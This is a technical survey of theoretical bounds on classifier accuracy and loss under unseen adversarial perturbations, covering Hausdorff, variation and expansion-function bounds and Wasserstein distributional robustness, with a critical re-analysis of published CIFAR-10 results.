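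For Euclidean distance, $\sqrt2/\gamma$ is enough. If the logits change by $\Delta$, the lead of the true class $y$ over a rival class $j$ changes by $\Delta_y-\Delta_j$, which is at most $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2$ in absolute value. This holds for every rival, so the margin, which is the smallest lead, also changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2$.

Now let $m_S(x)$ be the smallest margin the source attacker can reach on $x$, and let $\bar H$ be the average Hausdorff distance between the logits. The argument from loss to accuracy has four steps:

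1. The target risk under 0-1 loss is at most the target risk under ramp loss.
2. By the Hausdorff bound, the target risk under ramp loss is at most the source risk under ramp loss plus $\sqrt2\,\bar H/\gamma$.
3. The source risk under ramp loss is at most the share of inputs with $m_S(x)<\gamma$.
4. Subtracting the source risk under 0-1 loss, which is the share with $m_S(x)\le0$, leaves

$$R_T-R_S\;\le\;\Pr\big(0<m_S(x)<\gamma\big)+\frac{\sqrt2\,\bar H}{\gamma}.$$

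The average target displacement or variation can replace $\bar H$, at the price of a looser bound. A wider ramp shrinks the last term but counts more inputs in the first. Suppose a network has a source accuracy of 50% and $\bar H=0.5$, with these shares of inputs at small margins:

| $\gamma$ | Share with $0<m_S<\gamma$ (%) | $\sqrt2\,\bar H/\gamma$ (points) | Bound on the accuracy gap (points) |
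|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 35.4 | 45.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 17.7 | 37.7 |
| 8 | 45 | 8.8 | 53.8 |

The best of the three choices improves on the trivial limit of 50 points, but the widest ramp gives a bound worse than that limit. Unlike the bounds on loss, this bound does not depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten also multiplies $\bar H$ and the margins by ten, so a ramp ten times as wide gives the same bound.

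Averaging the distances loses information, because an input with a large margin can stay correctly classified even when its outputs move far. Comparing the margin with the distance for each input avoids this loss. If $m_S(x)>\sqrt2\,H(T(x),S(x))$, every target point is close enough to some source point to keep a positive margin. The gap in accuracy is therefore at most the share of inputs with $0<m_S(x)\le\sqrt2\,H(T(x),S(x))$, which is never larger than the ramp bound for any $\gamma$.

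Nern and colleagues proved a criterion of this kind with the clean picture as the source. A prediction of class $y$ survives if the features move by no more than

$$\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f(x)_y-f(x)_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}.$$

For the CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10, 13.4% of the pictures met this condition, while 42.2% stayed correct under attack, so the condition missed at least two thirds of the pictures that stayed correct. When the team doubled the budget to 16/255, 18.4% of the pictures still stayed correct, more than had met the condition at 8/255. The ImageNet network did better on natural scenes, where 56.2% of the pictures met the condition and 85.3% stayed correct under attack. For the same network on CIFAR-10, only 0.1% met the condition and 16% stayed correct.

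### The sampling term

The bounds so far compare population risks. Theorem 3.1 is a statement about $n$ sampled inputs, on which one measures the displacements, and it adds

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

to cover sampling error, where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent numbers can stray from its expectation. The limit is proportional to the width of the range in which the numbers lie.

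Nern and colleagues apply the inequality to the loss under attack minus the clean loss. This difference is never negative, so its range has width $B$. The proof of Theorem 3.1 keeps the same width for the difference between two attacks. Without containment, either attack may do more harm on a given input, so the difference can lie anywhere from $-B$ to $B$. The width is $2B$, and the proof as written only supports a term twice as large. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the two versions are:

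| Limit on the loss | Term as printed | Term with the full range |
|---|---|---|
| $B=1$ (ramp loss) | 0.0136 | 0.0272 |
| $B=32.3$ (the cross-entropy example) | 0.44 | 0.88 |

The theorem is still correct, because counting every negative difference as zero repairs the proof. This can only raise the average, so an upper bound on the new average also bounds the gap. Displacements are never negative, so they still bound each difference. The new differences lie between 0 and $B$, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the printed term.

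For a ramp loss, 1.4 percentage points is small compared with the slack in the rest of the bound. But for cross-entropy with a large limit, the sampling term alone can be nearly as large as a typical gap.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires the network to be fixed before the inputs are drawn. It therefore doesn't apply to displacements measured on the training images, although regularisers built on these bounds have to use them. Choosing a checkpoint on the test set causes a milder version of the same problem. Dai and colleagues (2022) trained for 200 epochs and evaluated each network at the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. Covering all 200 candidates requires replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/200$, which raises the term for $B=1$ from 0.0136 to 0.0212.

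### Why a computed bound is not a guarantee

Each of these formulas contains a maximum over a perturbation set, which researchers look for in practice with gradient search. To estimate variation, Dai and colleagues (2022) started from two random points in the set and ran PGD on both at once to push their outputs apart. Nern and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD to find the largest movement of the features.

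Such a search can miss the true maximum but never exceed it, so the computed value may be lower than the true upper bound, and even lower than the gap it is supposed to limit. If the search in the first example found a target displacement of only 0.4 instead of 1.5, the computed bound would be 0.4 and the true gap 0.5. The 13.4% of pictures that met the criterion above all survived the attack, but they are not certified as robust without a proven limit on how far their features can move.

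The Hausdorff distance is even harder to estimate because it has a minimum inside the maximum. The estimate can be too large if the search misses the nearest source output, or too small if it misses the most distant target output. This is a practical reason to use the target displacement instead, even though its bound is looser.

A verifier can replace the search by bounding the displacement from above, for example with the logit ranges from interval bound propagation. But the same ranges can be used for the usual certificate check on the prediction. That check certifies at least as many pictures, because it uses the direction in which each logit moves, which the displacement leaves out.

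Gradient search has a similar drawback, because anyone who can search the target set for the largest displacement can usually search it for misclassifications too, and so measure the gap directly. Searching for displacement has an advantage when labels are missing or the final layer does not exist yet. If nobody can search the target set, these bounds cannot be computed unless something else connects the target variation to the source.

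## Predicting the loss under an attack not seen in training

Developers can estimate the source variation during training. An expansion function limits how large the target variation can be for a given source variation, so developers can apply the variation bound before anyone is able to search the target set.

### The three conditions

Ye, Xie and colleagues introduced expansion functions in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) to study domain shift, in which a network trained on data from some domains is applied to data from others. In their paper, variation measures how much a feature's distribution differs between domains. The expansion function relates variation across the training domains to variation across all domains.

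Dai and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to attacks. Write $\mathcal{V}_S$ and $\mathcal{V}_T$ for a network's variation over the source and the target. An expansion function from $S$ to $T$ is a function $s$ of non-negative numbers, possibly with infinite values, that meets three conditions:

1. It is increasing, and $s(v)\ge v$ for every $v$.
2. $s(0)=0$, and $s(v)$ approaches 0 as $v$ approaches 0.
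3. $\mathcal{V}_T\le s(\mathcal{V}_S)$ for every network in the class.

Requiring $s(v)\ge v$ does not loosen the bound when the target contains the source, because then $\mathcal{V}_T\ge\mathcal{V}_S$ anyway. Condition 2 excludes a useless $s$ that is infinite everywhere. It requires that networks whose outputs barely change under the source attack also barely change under the target attack. Some sources cannot meet this condition, such as one that allows the attacker to submit only the clean image.

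Putting condition 3 into the variation bound gives

$$R_T(f)\;\le\;R_S(f)+L\,\sigma\,s(\mathcal{V}_S).$$

The target now enters only through $s$. Since $s$ is increasing, reducing the source variation can only lower the second term, whichever target the network faces. But calculating a numerical value requires knowing $s$ for that target.

For most network classes, the best possible $s$ is a straight line. Multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by a constant multiplies every logit, and therefore both variations, by that constant, so the ratio $\mathcal{V}_T/\mathcal{V}_S$ stays the same. Suppose the class contains all these rescaled copies and the ratio has no upper bound. One could then pick networks with larger and larger ratios and rescale each so that $\mathcal{V}_T=1$. Their source variations would shrink to zero while their target variations stayed at 1, which violates condition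 2. So an expansion function exists only if the ratio is bounded, and the smallest such function is $s(v)=kv$, where $k$ is the least upper bound of the ratio.

### Linear feature extractors

Dai and colleagues (2022) prove in Theorem 4.7 that a linear expansion function exists for features of the form $h(x)=Wx+b$. The source threat model is an $\ell_p$ ball, and the target is its union with another $\ell_p$ ball, which may use a different norm or a larger radius. The theorem assumes that the condition number of $W$, the ratio $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ of the largest to the smallest factor by which $W$ stretches a vector, is at most $B$.

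For an $\ell_\infty$ ball whose radius grows from $\varepsilon_S$ to $\varepsilon_T$, with $d$ input values, the proof runs as follows:

1. Two points in the target ball are at most $2\varepsilon_T\sqrt d$ apart in Euclidean distance, and $W$ stretches that distance by at most $\sigma_{\max}$. Hence $\mathcal{V}_T\le 2\varepsilon_T\sqrt d\,\sigma_{\max}$.
2. The source ball contains points at least $2\varepsilon_S$ apart, and $W$ stretches distances by at least $\sigma_{\min}$. Hence $\mathcal{V}_S\ge 2\varepsilon_S\,\sigma_{\min}$.
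3. Dividing the first inequality by the second gives a slope of $\sqrt d\,B\,\varepsilon_T/\varepsilon_S$.

On CIFAR-10, when the radius doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, the lemma gives a slope of $\sqrt{3072}\times 2B\approx 111B$. The exact slope for a linear extractor is 2, because every pair of perturbations in the target ball is double a pair in the source ball, and doubling both perturbations doubles the distance between their outputs. Even with $B=1$, the smallest possible value, the lemma's slope is about 55 times too large.

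The excess arises because step 1 pairs the longest available perturbation with the most stretched direction, while step 2 pairs a short perturbation with the least stretched one. No single $W$ can produce both the worst case for the target and the mildest case for the source.

The assumption about $B$ is unnecessary. The $\ell_\infty$ source ball contains an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon_S$, so the attacker can move a distance of $\varepsilon_S$ in the most stretched direction. Therefore $\mathcal{V}_S\ge 2\varepsilon_S\,\sigma_{\max}$, and $B$ drops out of the slope. The same argument works for every other $\ell_p$ source, with a smaller inner ball when $p$ is below 2. A matrix that turns 3,072 pixel values into ten logits sends many directions to zero, so its smallest stretch is zero and step 2 gives no useful bound. Removing the assumption therefore makes the theorem much more widely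 applicable.

### A check with random linear extractors

Dai and colleagues (2022) tested the linear case on artificial data. They drew 1,000 points from each of two Gaussian distributions, clipped the coordinates to the range 0 to 1, and generated 100 linear extractors with random weights. They computed the source and target variation of each extractor, which gave one point per extractor. They then found the lowest line through the origin that lies on or above all 100 of these points. Its slope is the largest ratio of target to source variation.

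With an $\ell_2$ source of radius 0.01 and an $\ell_\infty$ target of radius 0.05, the slope was about 21 when the data had 25 dimensions and 39 when they had 100. The ratio for a linear extractor can be at most $5\sqrt d$, which is 25 and 50 respectively, so the random extractors came within about 20% of the limit. The growth from 21 to 39 is also close to the doubling expected from $\sqrt d$ scaling.

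The slope hardly changed with the spread of the clouds or the number of features. The spread should not matter, because a given perturbation changes a linear extractor's output by the same amount at every input.

### Slopes fitted to ResNet-18 networks

The team then did the same for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. For each source they trained networks adversarially, some with a penalty on the source variation (variation regularisation). They saved a checkpoint every ten epochs and the best one, which gave 315 checkpoints per source from 15 training runs. The next table compares the fitted slopes with the values for linear extractors. The StAdv slopes follow from the team's published loss predictions.

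| Source | Target | Lemma for linear extractors | Largest ratio for any linear extractor | Fitted slope, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 111$B$ | 2 | 1.72 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Source plus $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 55$B$ | 15.9 | 1.00 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | StAdv, 0.05 | – | – | 1.29 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Source plus $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 3.5$B$ | 3.5 | 16.12 |
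| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | 2$B$ | 2 | 1.14 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | StAdv, 0.05 | – | – | about 14 |

Dai and colleagues (2022) describe these slopes as relatively small and suggest that a linear expansion function appears because neural networks are piecewise linear. The fourth row is evidence against this explanation. If a network were affine throughout each perturbation set, its ratio could not exceed 3.5, but at least one checkpoint reached 16. The $\ell_\infty$ ball must therefore extend into regions where the network is far more sensitive than within the $\ell_2$ ball. Piecewise linearity does not limit how much sensitivity can change between regions.

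The plots also cannot show that an expansion function exists for ResNet-18. Any finite set of networks with non-zero source variation has a largest ratio of target to source variation, so a suitable line always exists for the networks already tested. The experiment measures the slope of that line. Dai and colleagues (2022) say it is unclear whether an expansion function between $\ell_p$ balls exists for neural networks.

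A new network could exceed the fitted slope. The 315 checkpoints come from only 15 runs, so they are not independent. If a new run were interchangeable with those 15, it would have about a one in sixteen chance of containing the steepest checkpoint and so exceeding the slope fitted to the others. This estimate does not apply to a network with a different architecture or training method.

Training affects the slope. The slopes for $\ell_\infty$ targets were smaller among 300 ResNet-18 networks with random weights than among the trained networks. The choice of layer seems to matter less, because measuring variation in the features before the final layer gave similar slopes.

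With StAdv as the source, at a budget of 0.03, a straight line fitted badly. Across 60 checkpoints, the ratio of target to source variation was much higher for networks whose source variation was near zero. For the $\ell_p$ sources, too, the line lay further above the points as source variation grew. Reducing source variation may therefore reduce target variation by a smaller factor. This is worrying for condition 2, which is about source variation approaching zero.

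### Twelve predictions compared with measured losses

An appendix to the same paper contains a direct test. For each source, Dai and colleagues (2022) took one ordinary adversarially trained network and one with variation regularisation, and used the fitted slopes to predict the cross-entropy loss under three targets. Because they measured variation on the logits, $\sigma=1$, and the prediction is

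$$\text{source loss}+\sqrt2\times\text{slope}\times\mathcal{V}_S.$$

For the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ network, the source loss was 0.93 and the source variation was 4.90. The fitted slope for doubling the radius is 1.72, so the predicted rise is $1.414\times1.72\times4.90\approx11.92$ and the predicted loss is 12.85. The measured loss was 2.44, a rise of 1.51, so the predicted rise is 7.9 times the measured one.

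The remaining cases are in the table. The last column is the predicted rise divided by the measured rise, so a value below 1 means the supposed upper bound was too low.

| Source and training | $\mathcal{V}_S$ | Source loss | Target | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Ratio of rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, ordinary | 4.90 | 0.93 | $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 7.9 |
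| | | | Source plus $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 | no measured rise |
| | | | StAdv | 9.87 | 5.13 | 2.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$, regularised | 0.98 | 1.26 | $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 3.64 | 1.76 | 4.8 |
| | | | Source plus $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 2.64 | 1.27 | over 100 |
| | | | StAdv | 3.05 | 2.11 | 2.1 |
| $\ell_2$, ordinary | 0.78 | 0.64 | Source plus $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 | 8.9 |
| | | | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 0.98 |
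| | | | StAdv | 16.51 | 12.26 | 1.4 |
| $\ell_2$, regularised | 0.20 | 0.85 | Source plus $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 5.38 | 1.77 | 4.9 |
| | | | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | 1.16 | 1.51 | 0.47 |
| | | | StAdv | 4.88 | 2.10 | 3.2 |

Two of the twelve predictions turned out too low. The ten that held are all above 2.30, the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability, so none of them could have shown that the network would do better than guessing under the new attack. The predicted loss of 12.85 corresponds to a geometric mean probability, over the images, of about three in a million for the true class, whereas the measured loss of 2.44 corresponds to about 9%.

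The measured losses are estimates from attacks, so the true losses may be higher and the true ratios lower, especially for StAdv. Only a very large error in these estimates would explain the ratios near 8.

The predictions also failed to identify the most harmful target. For a given source, the target with the steepest fitted slope always gets the highest prediction, so the predicted order of the targets is the same for every network. The $\ell_\infty$ target ranked first with both sources, but StAdv caused the highest measured loss in all four networks. For the ordinary $\ell_2$ network, StAdv raised the loss by 11.6, almost six times as much as the $\ell_\infty$ target did.

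### What regularisation changes

Dai and colleagues (2022) observe that the predictions are generally better for networks with small source variation. In absolute terms, this holds for five of the six targets. For example, the error for $\ell_\infty$ at 16/255 fell from 10.41 to 1.88.

Much of this improvement is automatic. Regularisation reduced the source variation of the $\ell_\infty$ network by a factor of five, from 4.90 to 0.98, so every predicted rise for that source also fell by a factor of five. Whether the prediction became more accurate relative to the true rise depends on how much the true rise fell:

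- For $\ell_\infty$ at 16/255, the measured rise fell by a factor of 3, so the ratio improved from 7.9 to 4.8.
- For StAdv from the $\ell_\infty$ source, it fell by almost exactly 5, from 4.20 to 0.85. The ratio stayed at 2.1, although the absolute error fell from 4.74 to 0.94.
- For StAdv from the $\ell_2$ source, the measured rise fell by a factor of 9 while source variation fell by a factor of 4. The ratio got worse, from 1.4 to 3.2.

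No fixed correction turns the bound into a usable estimate, because the factor needed with the $\ell_2$ source differs between the two networks. Halving the bound might work for StAdv, where both ratios are 2.1.

The comparison supports the idea that source variation is related to the gap. In all five cases where the ordinary network had a measurable rise in loss, the regularised network had a smaller rise and a lower target loss, even though it started from a higher source loss. But a lower loss need not mean more correct predictions, so accuracy is needed to tell whether the network became more robust or only less confident. For example, dividing every logit by five would also have reduced the source variation from 4.90 to 0.98, without changing any predicted class.

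### Where the excess comes from

When the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 was added to the $\ell_\infty$ source, the fitted slope was 1.00, so the extra perturbations did not increase the estimated variation of any checkpoint. The ordinary network's loss also stayed at 0.93, although the bound allows a rise of up to $1.414\times4.90=6.93$.

Under Condition 1, $s(v)\ge v$, so the predicted rise is at least $\sqrt2\,\mathcal{V}_S$, even when source and target are identical. This minimum comes from the variation bound itself, so a better expansion function cannot reduce it.

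Dai and colleagues (2022) attribute the large errors for $\ell_\infty$ targets to the straight line, which lies far above the points at high source variation, and suggest a logarithmic curve instead. This explanation fits the $\ell_2$ source well. The minimum rise for the ordinary network is $1.414\times0.78\approx1.10$, but the fitted slope raises the prediction to 17.88. The measured rise of 2.01 is compatible with a slope as low as 1.8, so a curve that followed the data more closely might remove most of the error.

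For the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ network, the prediction for 16/255 is 10.41 too high. Reducing the line's slope from 1.72 to its minimum of 1 would remove 4.99 of this, less than half, and leave 5.42.

A logarithmic curve also could not be an expansion function for the full class of ResNet-18 networks, because the rescaling argument implies that the best expansion function for that class, if one exists, is a straight line. The curve would describe only the networks that one training procedure tends to produce, and multiplying such a network's logits by a constant could move the network above the curve.

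### When the prediction is too low

Two of the twelve predictions were lower than the measured loss. Both were for doubling the radius of an $\ell_2$ source. The predicted loss was 1.91 and the measured loss 1.93 for the ordinary network, compared with 1.16 and 1.51 for the regularised one. The paper's table lists only absolute errors (0.02 and 0.35), which makes the ordinary network's prediction look like the best of the twelve.

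The upper bound was too low, so one of the numbers used to compute it must be wrong. Rearranging the variation bound shows that the fitted slope of 1.14 is too small for the regularised network. The network's loss rose by at least $1.51-0.85=0.66$, so its target variation must be at least $0.66/\sqrt2\approx0.47$. Its source variation is 0.20, so the ratio of target to source variation is at least 2.3, about twice the fitted slope.

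If this network was one of the 315 checkpoints, the search must have found a target variation of at most $1.14\times0.20\approx0.23$, less than half the true value. If it was not, the slope may not hold for a new network. An underestimated source loss or source variation could also contribute. For the source loss alone to explain the failure, the attack would have had to miss 0.35 of it, which is a lot for an $\ell_2$ attack at this radius.

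An incomplete search is plausible, because 1.14 is oddly low. Any linear extractor has a ratio of exactly 2 when the radius doubles, and the $\ell_\infty$ networks were fairly close to that at 1.72. The search for $\ell_2$ variation during training took ten steps of length 0.075 from each of two random points. In 3,072 dimensions, random points are hardly separated along the direction to which the network is most sensitive, and ten steps move each of them by at most 0.75. That is enough to get close to the edge of a ball of radius 0.5, but well short of the edge of a ball of radius 1. If the evaluation used the same settings, the measured ratio would be well below 2 even for a perfectly linear network.

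With a slope of 2.3, the predicted loss for the ordinary network would be about 3.2 instead of 1.91. The predicted increase in loss would then be twice the measured one, in line with the StAdv results from the $\ell_\infty$ source. The prediction of 1.91 seems to have come close to the measured 1.93 by accident, because an underestimated slope cancelled the usual slack.

The same error could affect the other slopes. Each slope is the maximum, over networks, of a ratio between two estimated maxima, and a weak search for the target's maximum lowers the slope. Predictions for the other targets have so much slack that a slope half its true size might go unnoticed.

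### What a fitted slope can be used for

The twelve cases support the warning from Dai and colleagues (2022) that their bounds may be poor predictors. Fitting a slope also required the team to search the target set on hundreds of checkpoints, which takes a working search method for the target. For an attack that nobody has thought of yet, there is no slope to put into the formula. That leaves only the qualitative advice to keep source variation low, which also assumes that an expansion function exists.

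If the target is known, a fitted slope could still save work by estimating the loss for each new network without another search. But the team could also have attacked the same checkpoints and fitted target loss directly to source loss and source variation, which would avoid the slack in the variation bound. Neither this direct fit nor a slope fitted to a sample of networks comes with a guarantee.

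*HYPO* (2024), a paper on domain shift, restates Ye and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the error, both based on variation. For attacks, Dai and colleagues (2022) used the expansion function to derive an upper bound but no lower bound.

The 2025 theorem from Dai and colleagues needs no expansion function, but it cannot predict the loss under an attack that nobody can run. Their fine-tuning experiment did not compare predicted with measured target losses. They point out that their theory covers a single network at a time, so it does not relate a network's loss before fine-tuning to its loss afterwards.

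They also call for ways to measure how similar a new attack is to the known ones, which would help developers decide whether fine-tuning is enough or they must train from scratch. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets of outputs is a natural candidate, and the 2022 paper proposes it as a measure of how difficult a target is for a given source. Unlike a fitted slope, it is specific to the network, but it too requires a search of the target set.

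## Bounds for small budgets and for attackers who act on the whole distribution

So far, every threat model has given the attacker a separate set of allowed changes for each input. Another kind of attacker has one budget for the whole dataset and can change fragile inputs a little and sturdier ones more. Switching to this attacker also changes the threat model, and it can create a large gap in robust risk even if the distance and the size of the budget stay the same.

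### Average budgets and the Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Turning a distribution $P$ into another distribution $Q$ means moving probability from place to place, and a transport plan specifies how much goes where. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\min_{\text{plans}}\big(\text{average of }(\text{distance moved})^p\big)^{1/p}.$$

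For $p=1$ this is the average distance moved. For $p=2$ it is the root mean square, which gives long moves more weight. The longest moves dominate as $p$ grows, and $W_\infty$ is the longest move in the best plan. For classifiers, plans may change the input but not its label.

A distribution-level threat model lets the attacker replace $P$ with any $Q$ satisfying $W_p(P,Q)\le\delta$, and the robust risk is the highest expected loss over all such $Q$. When $p=\infty$, this is the per-input budget, under which no input may move farther than $\delta$. An attack within that budget also satisfies the average budget that applies when $p$ is finite, so switching to the average budget cannot lower the robust risk. More generally, Chu (2026) notes in *Concave Certificates* that for a fixed $\delta$ the robust risk never increases as $p$ rises.

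An average budget does not limit how far any single input can move. With $p=2$ and $\delta=8/255$, the attacker can move a quarter of the images by 16/255 and leave the rest alone. The usual budgets are meant to preserve the true class of every image, but an average budget of the same size does not guarantee this.

### A worked example

Suppose a network correctly classifies four inputs that lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 from its decision boundary. An attacker with a per-input budget of 0.25 can push the first two across it, so the robust risk is 0.5.

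With an average budget of 0.25 and $p=1$, the attacker can move the four inputs a total distance of $4\times0.25=1$. Moving the three nearest inputs uses $0.1+0.2+0.6=0.9$. The remaining 0.1 is enough to move a ninth of the last input's probability, which raises the risk to $(3+\tfrac19)/4\approx0.78$. In a large dataset with many inputs at distance 0.9, the attacker would attack one in nine of them.

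For other values of $p$, the attacker pays the $p$-th power of each distance out of a total of $4\times0.25^p$:

| $p$ | Total budget | Cost of the two nearest inputs | Share of the third moved | Share of the fourth moved | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | all | 11% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 56% | 0 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.0156 | 0.0017 | 11% | 0 | 0.53 |
| ∞ | 0.25 for each input | – | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

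Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, describe the attacker's problem as a fractional knapsack problem, following earlier work by Ho-Nguyen and Wright. The best strategy is to attack the inputs nearest the boundary first and continue until the budget runs out. The calculation needs only the distribution of distances to the boundary, so the robustness curve exactly determines the risk under an average budget, but not the risk under a different norm.

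With distances found by attacks, the knapsack calculation gives a lower bound on the risk, and with certified distances an upper bound. There is also a cruder upper bound for when a certificate is available at only one radius $t$. An attacker with average budget $\delta$ can move at most a share $(\delta/t)^p$ of the probability farther than $t$, since otherwise those moves alone would exceed the budget. Writing $R(t)$ for the robust risk with per-input budget $t$, this gives

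$$R^{W_p}(\delta)\;\le\;R(t)+(\delta/t)^p .$$

For example, the student network of Melis and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 35.84% at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255. Under a $W_2$ budget of 2/255, its accuracy on the same images is therefore at least $35.84-6.25\approx29.6\%$. The certificate gives no guarantee at a $W_2$ budget of 8/255.

### How gradients give the rate of growth

Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, study how fast the robust risk, measured in loss, begins to rise as $\delta$ increases from zero. Their approach needs neither distances nor certificates.

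For a very small change, the loss on an input is almost linear. If $g_i$ is the size of the loss gradient at input $i$, measured in the dual norm, a change of length $b_i$ raises the loss by at most about $b_i g_i$. The attacker chooses the lengths $b_i$ to maximise the average of $b_i g_i$, subject to the average budget. By Hölder's inequality, the maximum is $\delta\Upsilon$, and so

$$V(\delta)=V(0)+\delta\,\Upsilon+o(\delta),\qquad \Upsilon=\big(\mathbb{E}\,g^q\big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

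where $V(\delta)$ is the robust risk and $o(\delta)$ is an error that becomes negligible compared with $\delta$ as $\delta$ shrinks. The result requires $p>1$ and a loss that is Lipschitz in the input.

$\Upsilon$ is the average gradient size for an attacker with a per-input budget, and the root mean square gradient size for the $W_2$ attacker ($p=2$), whose best attack moves each input a distance proportional to its gradient size. If four inputs have gradients of size 1, 1, 2 and 4, $\Upsilon$ is 2 for the per-input attacker and about 2.35 for the $W_2$ attacker. At $\delta=0.01$, the predicted gap in loss between the two attacks is therefore $0.01\times0.35=0.0035$.

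The same expansion gives an estimate for any pair of small threat models, including two different norms:

$$V_T-V_S\approx\delta_T\Upsilon_T-\delta_S\Upsilon_S .$$

The linear estimate takes one gradient per input and can be positive or negative, so unlike the bounds from variation and displacement, it doesn't start from a worst case that may be far from the truth. But it isn't a bound, because the true risk is higher than the estimate if the loss curves upwards.

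### From the rise in loss to accuracy

Let $A$ be clean accuracy, $A_\delta$ accuracy under the worst allowed attack, $C$ the average loss on correctly classified inputs, and $W$ the average loss on misclassified ones. The lower bound on accuracy from Bai and colleagues (2023) amounts to

$$A_\delta\;\ge\;A-\frac{V(\delta)-V(0)}{W-C}+o(\delta).$$

Each input that changes from right to wrong should raise the loss by about $W-C$, so a small rise in loss allows only a few such changes. If clean accuracy is 85%, $C=0.3$, $W=1.8$ and the loss rises by 0.15, accuracy falls by at most $0.15/1.5$, or 10 points. The method avoids a full attack by replacing $V(\delta)$ with $V(0)+\delta\Upsilon$ or with the loss after a single attack step, whichever gives the lower result. The accuracy after that single step is the upper bound, and it is valid at every budget.

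The lower bound is much less reliable. An input pushed just across the boundary may have a loss far below $W$, so counting $W-C$ for each error can underestimate the number of errors. The rise in loss also includes inputs whose prediction never changes, which inflates the estimate. This second effect is not guaranteed to outweigh the first at a given budget.

The theorem handles this by assuming that attacks move the group of correctly classified inputs and the group of misclassified ones by only $o(\delta)$. Taken literally, this assumption fails for an attack that shifts every image by $\delta$ without changing any prediction, since both groups then move by $\delta$. The conclusion still holds on a finite test set, for a simpler reason. A per-input attacker cannot cause new errors if its budget is smaller than the distance from the boundary to the closest correctly classified image. A $W_2$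 attacker can cause some, but their share shrinks with the square of $\delta$. The bound is therefore easy to satisfy as $\delta\to0$, but whether it holds at a budget of practical interest is an empirical question.

### Comparison with attacks

Bai and colleagues (2023) tested the bounds on about 60 CIFAR-10 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness and about 20 trained for $\ell_2$, all from RobustBench. They measured the share of its clean accuracy that each network keeps under attack. They computed the reference values with 50-step PGD for the per-input budgets and with a 50-step distribution-level version of PGD for $W_2$. The table gives the smallest and largest differences across the networks, in percentage points of clean accuracy.

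| Type of budget | Distance | Budget | Lower bound falls below the attack result by | Upper bound exceeds it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per input | $\ell_\infty$ | 2/255 | 0.7 to 3.5 | 0.4 to 1.9 |
| Per input | $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 0.9 to 6.1 | 1.2 to 4.3 |
| Per input | $\ell_2$ | 1/8 | 0.6 to 1.8 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Per input | $\ell_2$ | 1/4 | 1.5 to 4.3 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| $W_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 1/510 | 1.3 to 13.1 | 0.4 to 2.1 |
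| $W_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 1/255 | 1.9 to 19.9 | 0.7 to 3.9 |
| $W_2$ | $\ell_2$ | 1/32 | 3.6 to 8.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| $W_2$ | $\ell_2$ | 1/16 | 5.1 to 12.7 | 0.4 to 1.5 |

For small per-input budgets, the bounds are close, and computing them was roughly 360 to 1,600 times faster than running AutoAttack. Under $W_2$, the lower bound is often loose. For one WideResNet-28-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 1/255, the attack removed 2.9% of the clean accuracy, while the bound allowed a loss of 22.8%. The bounds were also close for small per-input budgets on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but under $W_2$ their tightness depended on the network.

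At the standard per-input budget of 8/255, the lower bound failed for some CIFAR-10 networks because it was higher than their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues (2023) attribute both problems to the curvature of $V(\delta)$. Cross-entropy under a per-input attack curves upwards, so a straight line underestimates the damage, while the loss they used for $W_2$ curves downwards, so the line overestimates it.

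They suggest recomputing the bound with the loss from a five-step attack and distrusting the straight line if the two results differ much. This check is sensible, but an attack can only understate $V(\delta)$, so the recomputed lower bound can still be too high.

The paper also uses Wasserstein budgets to account for the difference between the training data and the population. The expected distance between them shrinks like $N^{-1/n}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $n$ the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, with $N=50{,}000$ and $n=3072$, this factor is 0.996. Halving it would take about $2^{3072}$ times as many images, so the guarantees are too weak to be useful for images.

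### The 2023 attack and its weaknesses

The reference values for $W_2$ come from an attack that Bai and colleagues (2023) derived from the same expansion. At each step, it moves every image in proportion to its gradient, then rescales all the changes to fit the common budget. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) adapts this approach to neural networks that choose trades to offset financial risk, with the budget divided among price paths.

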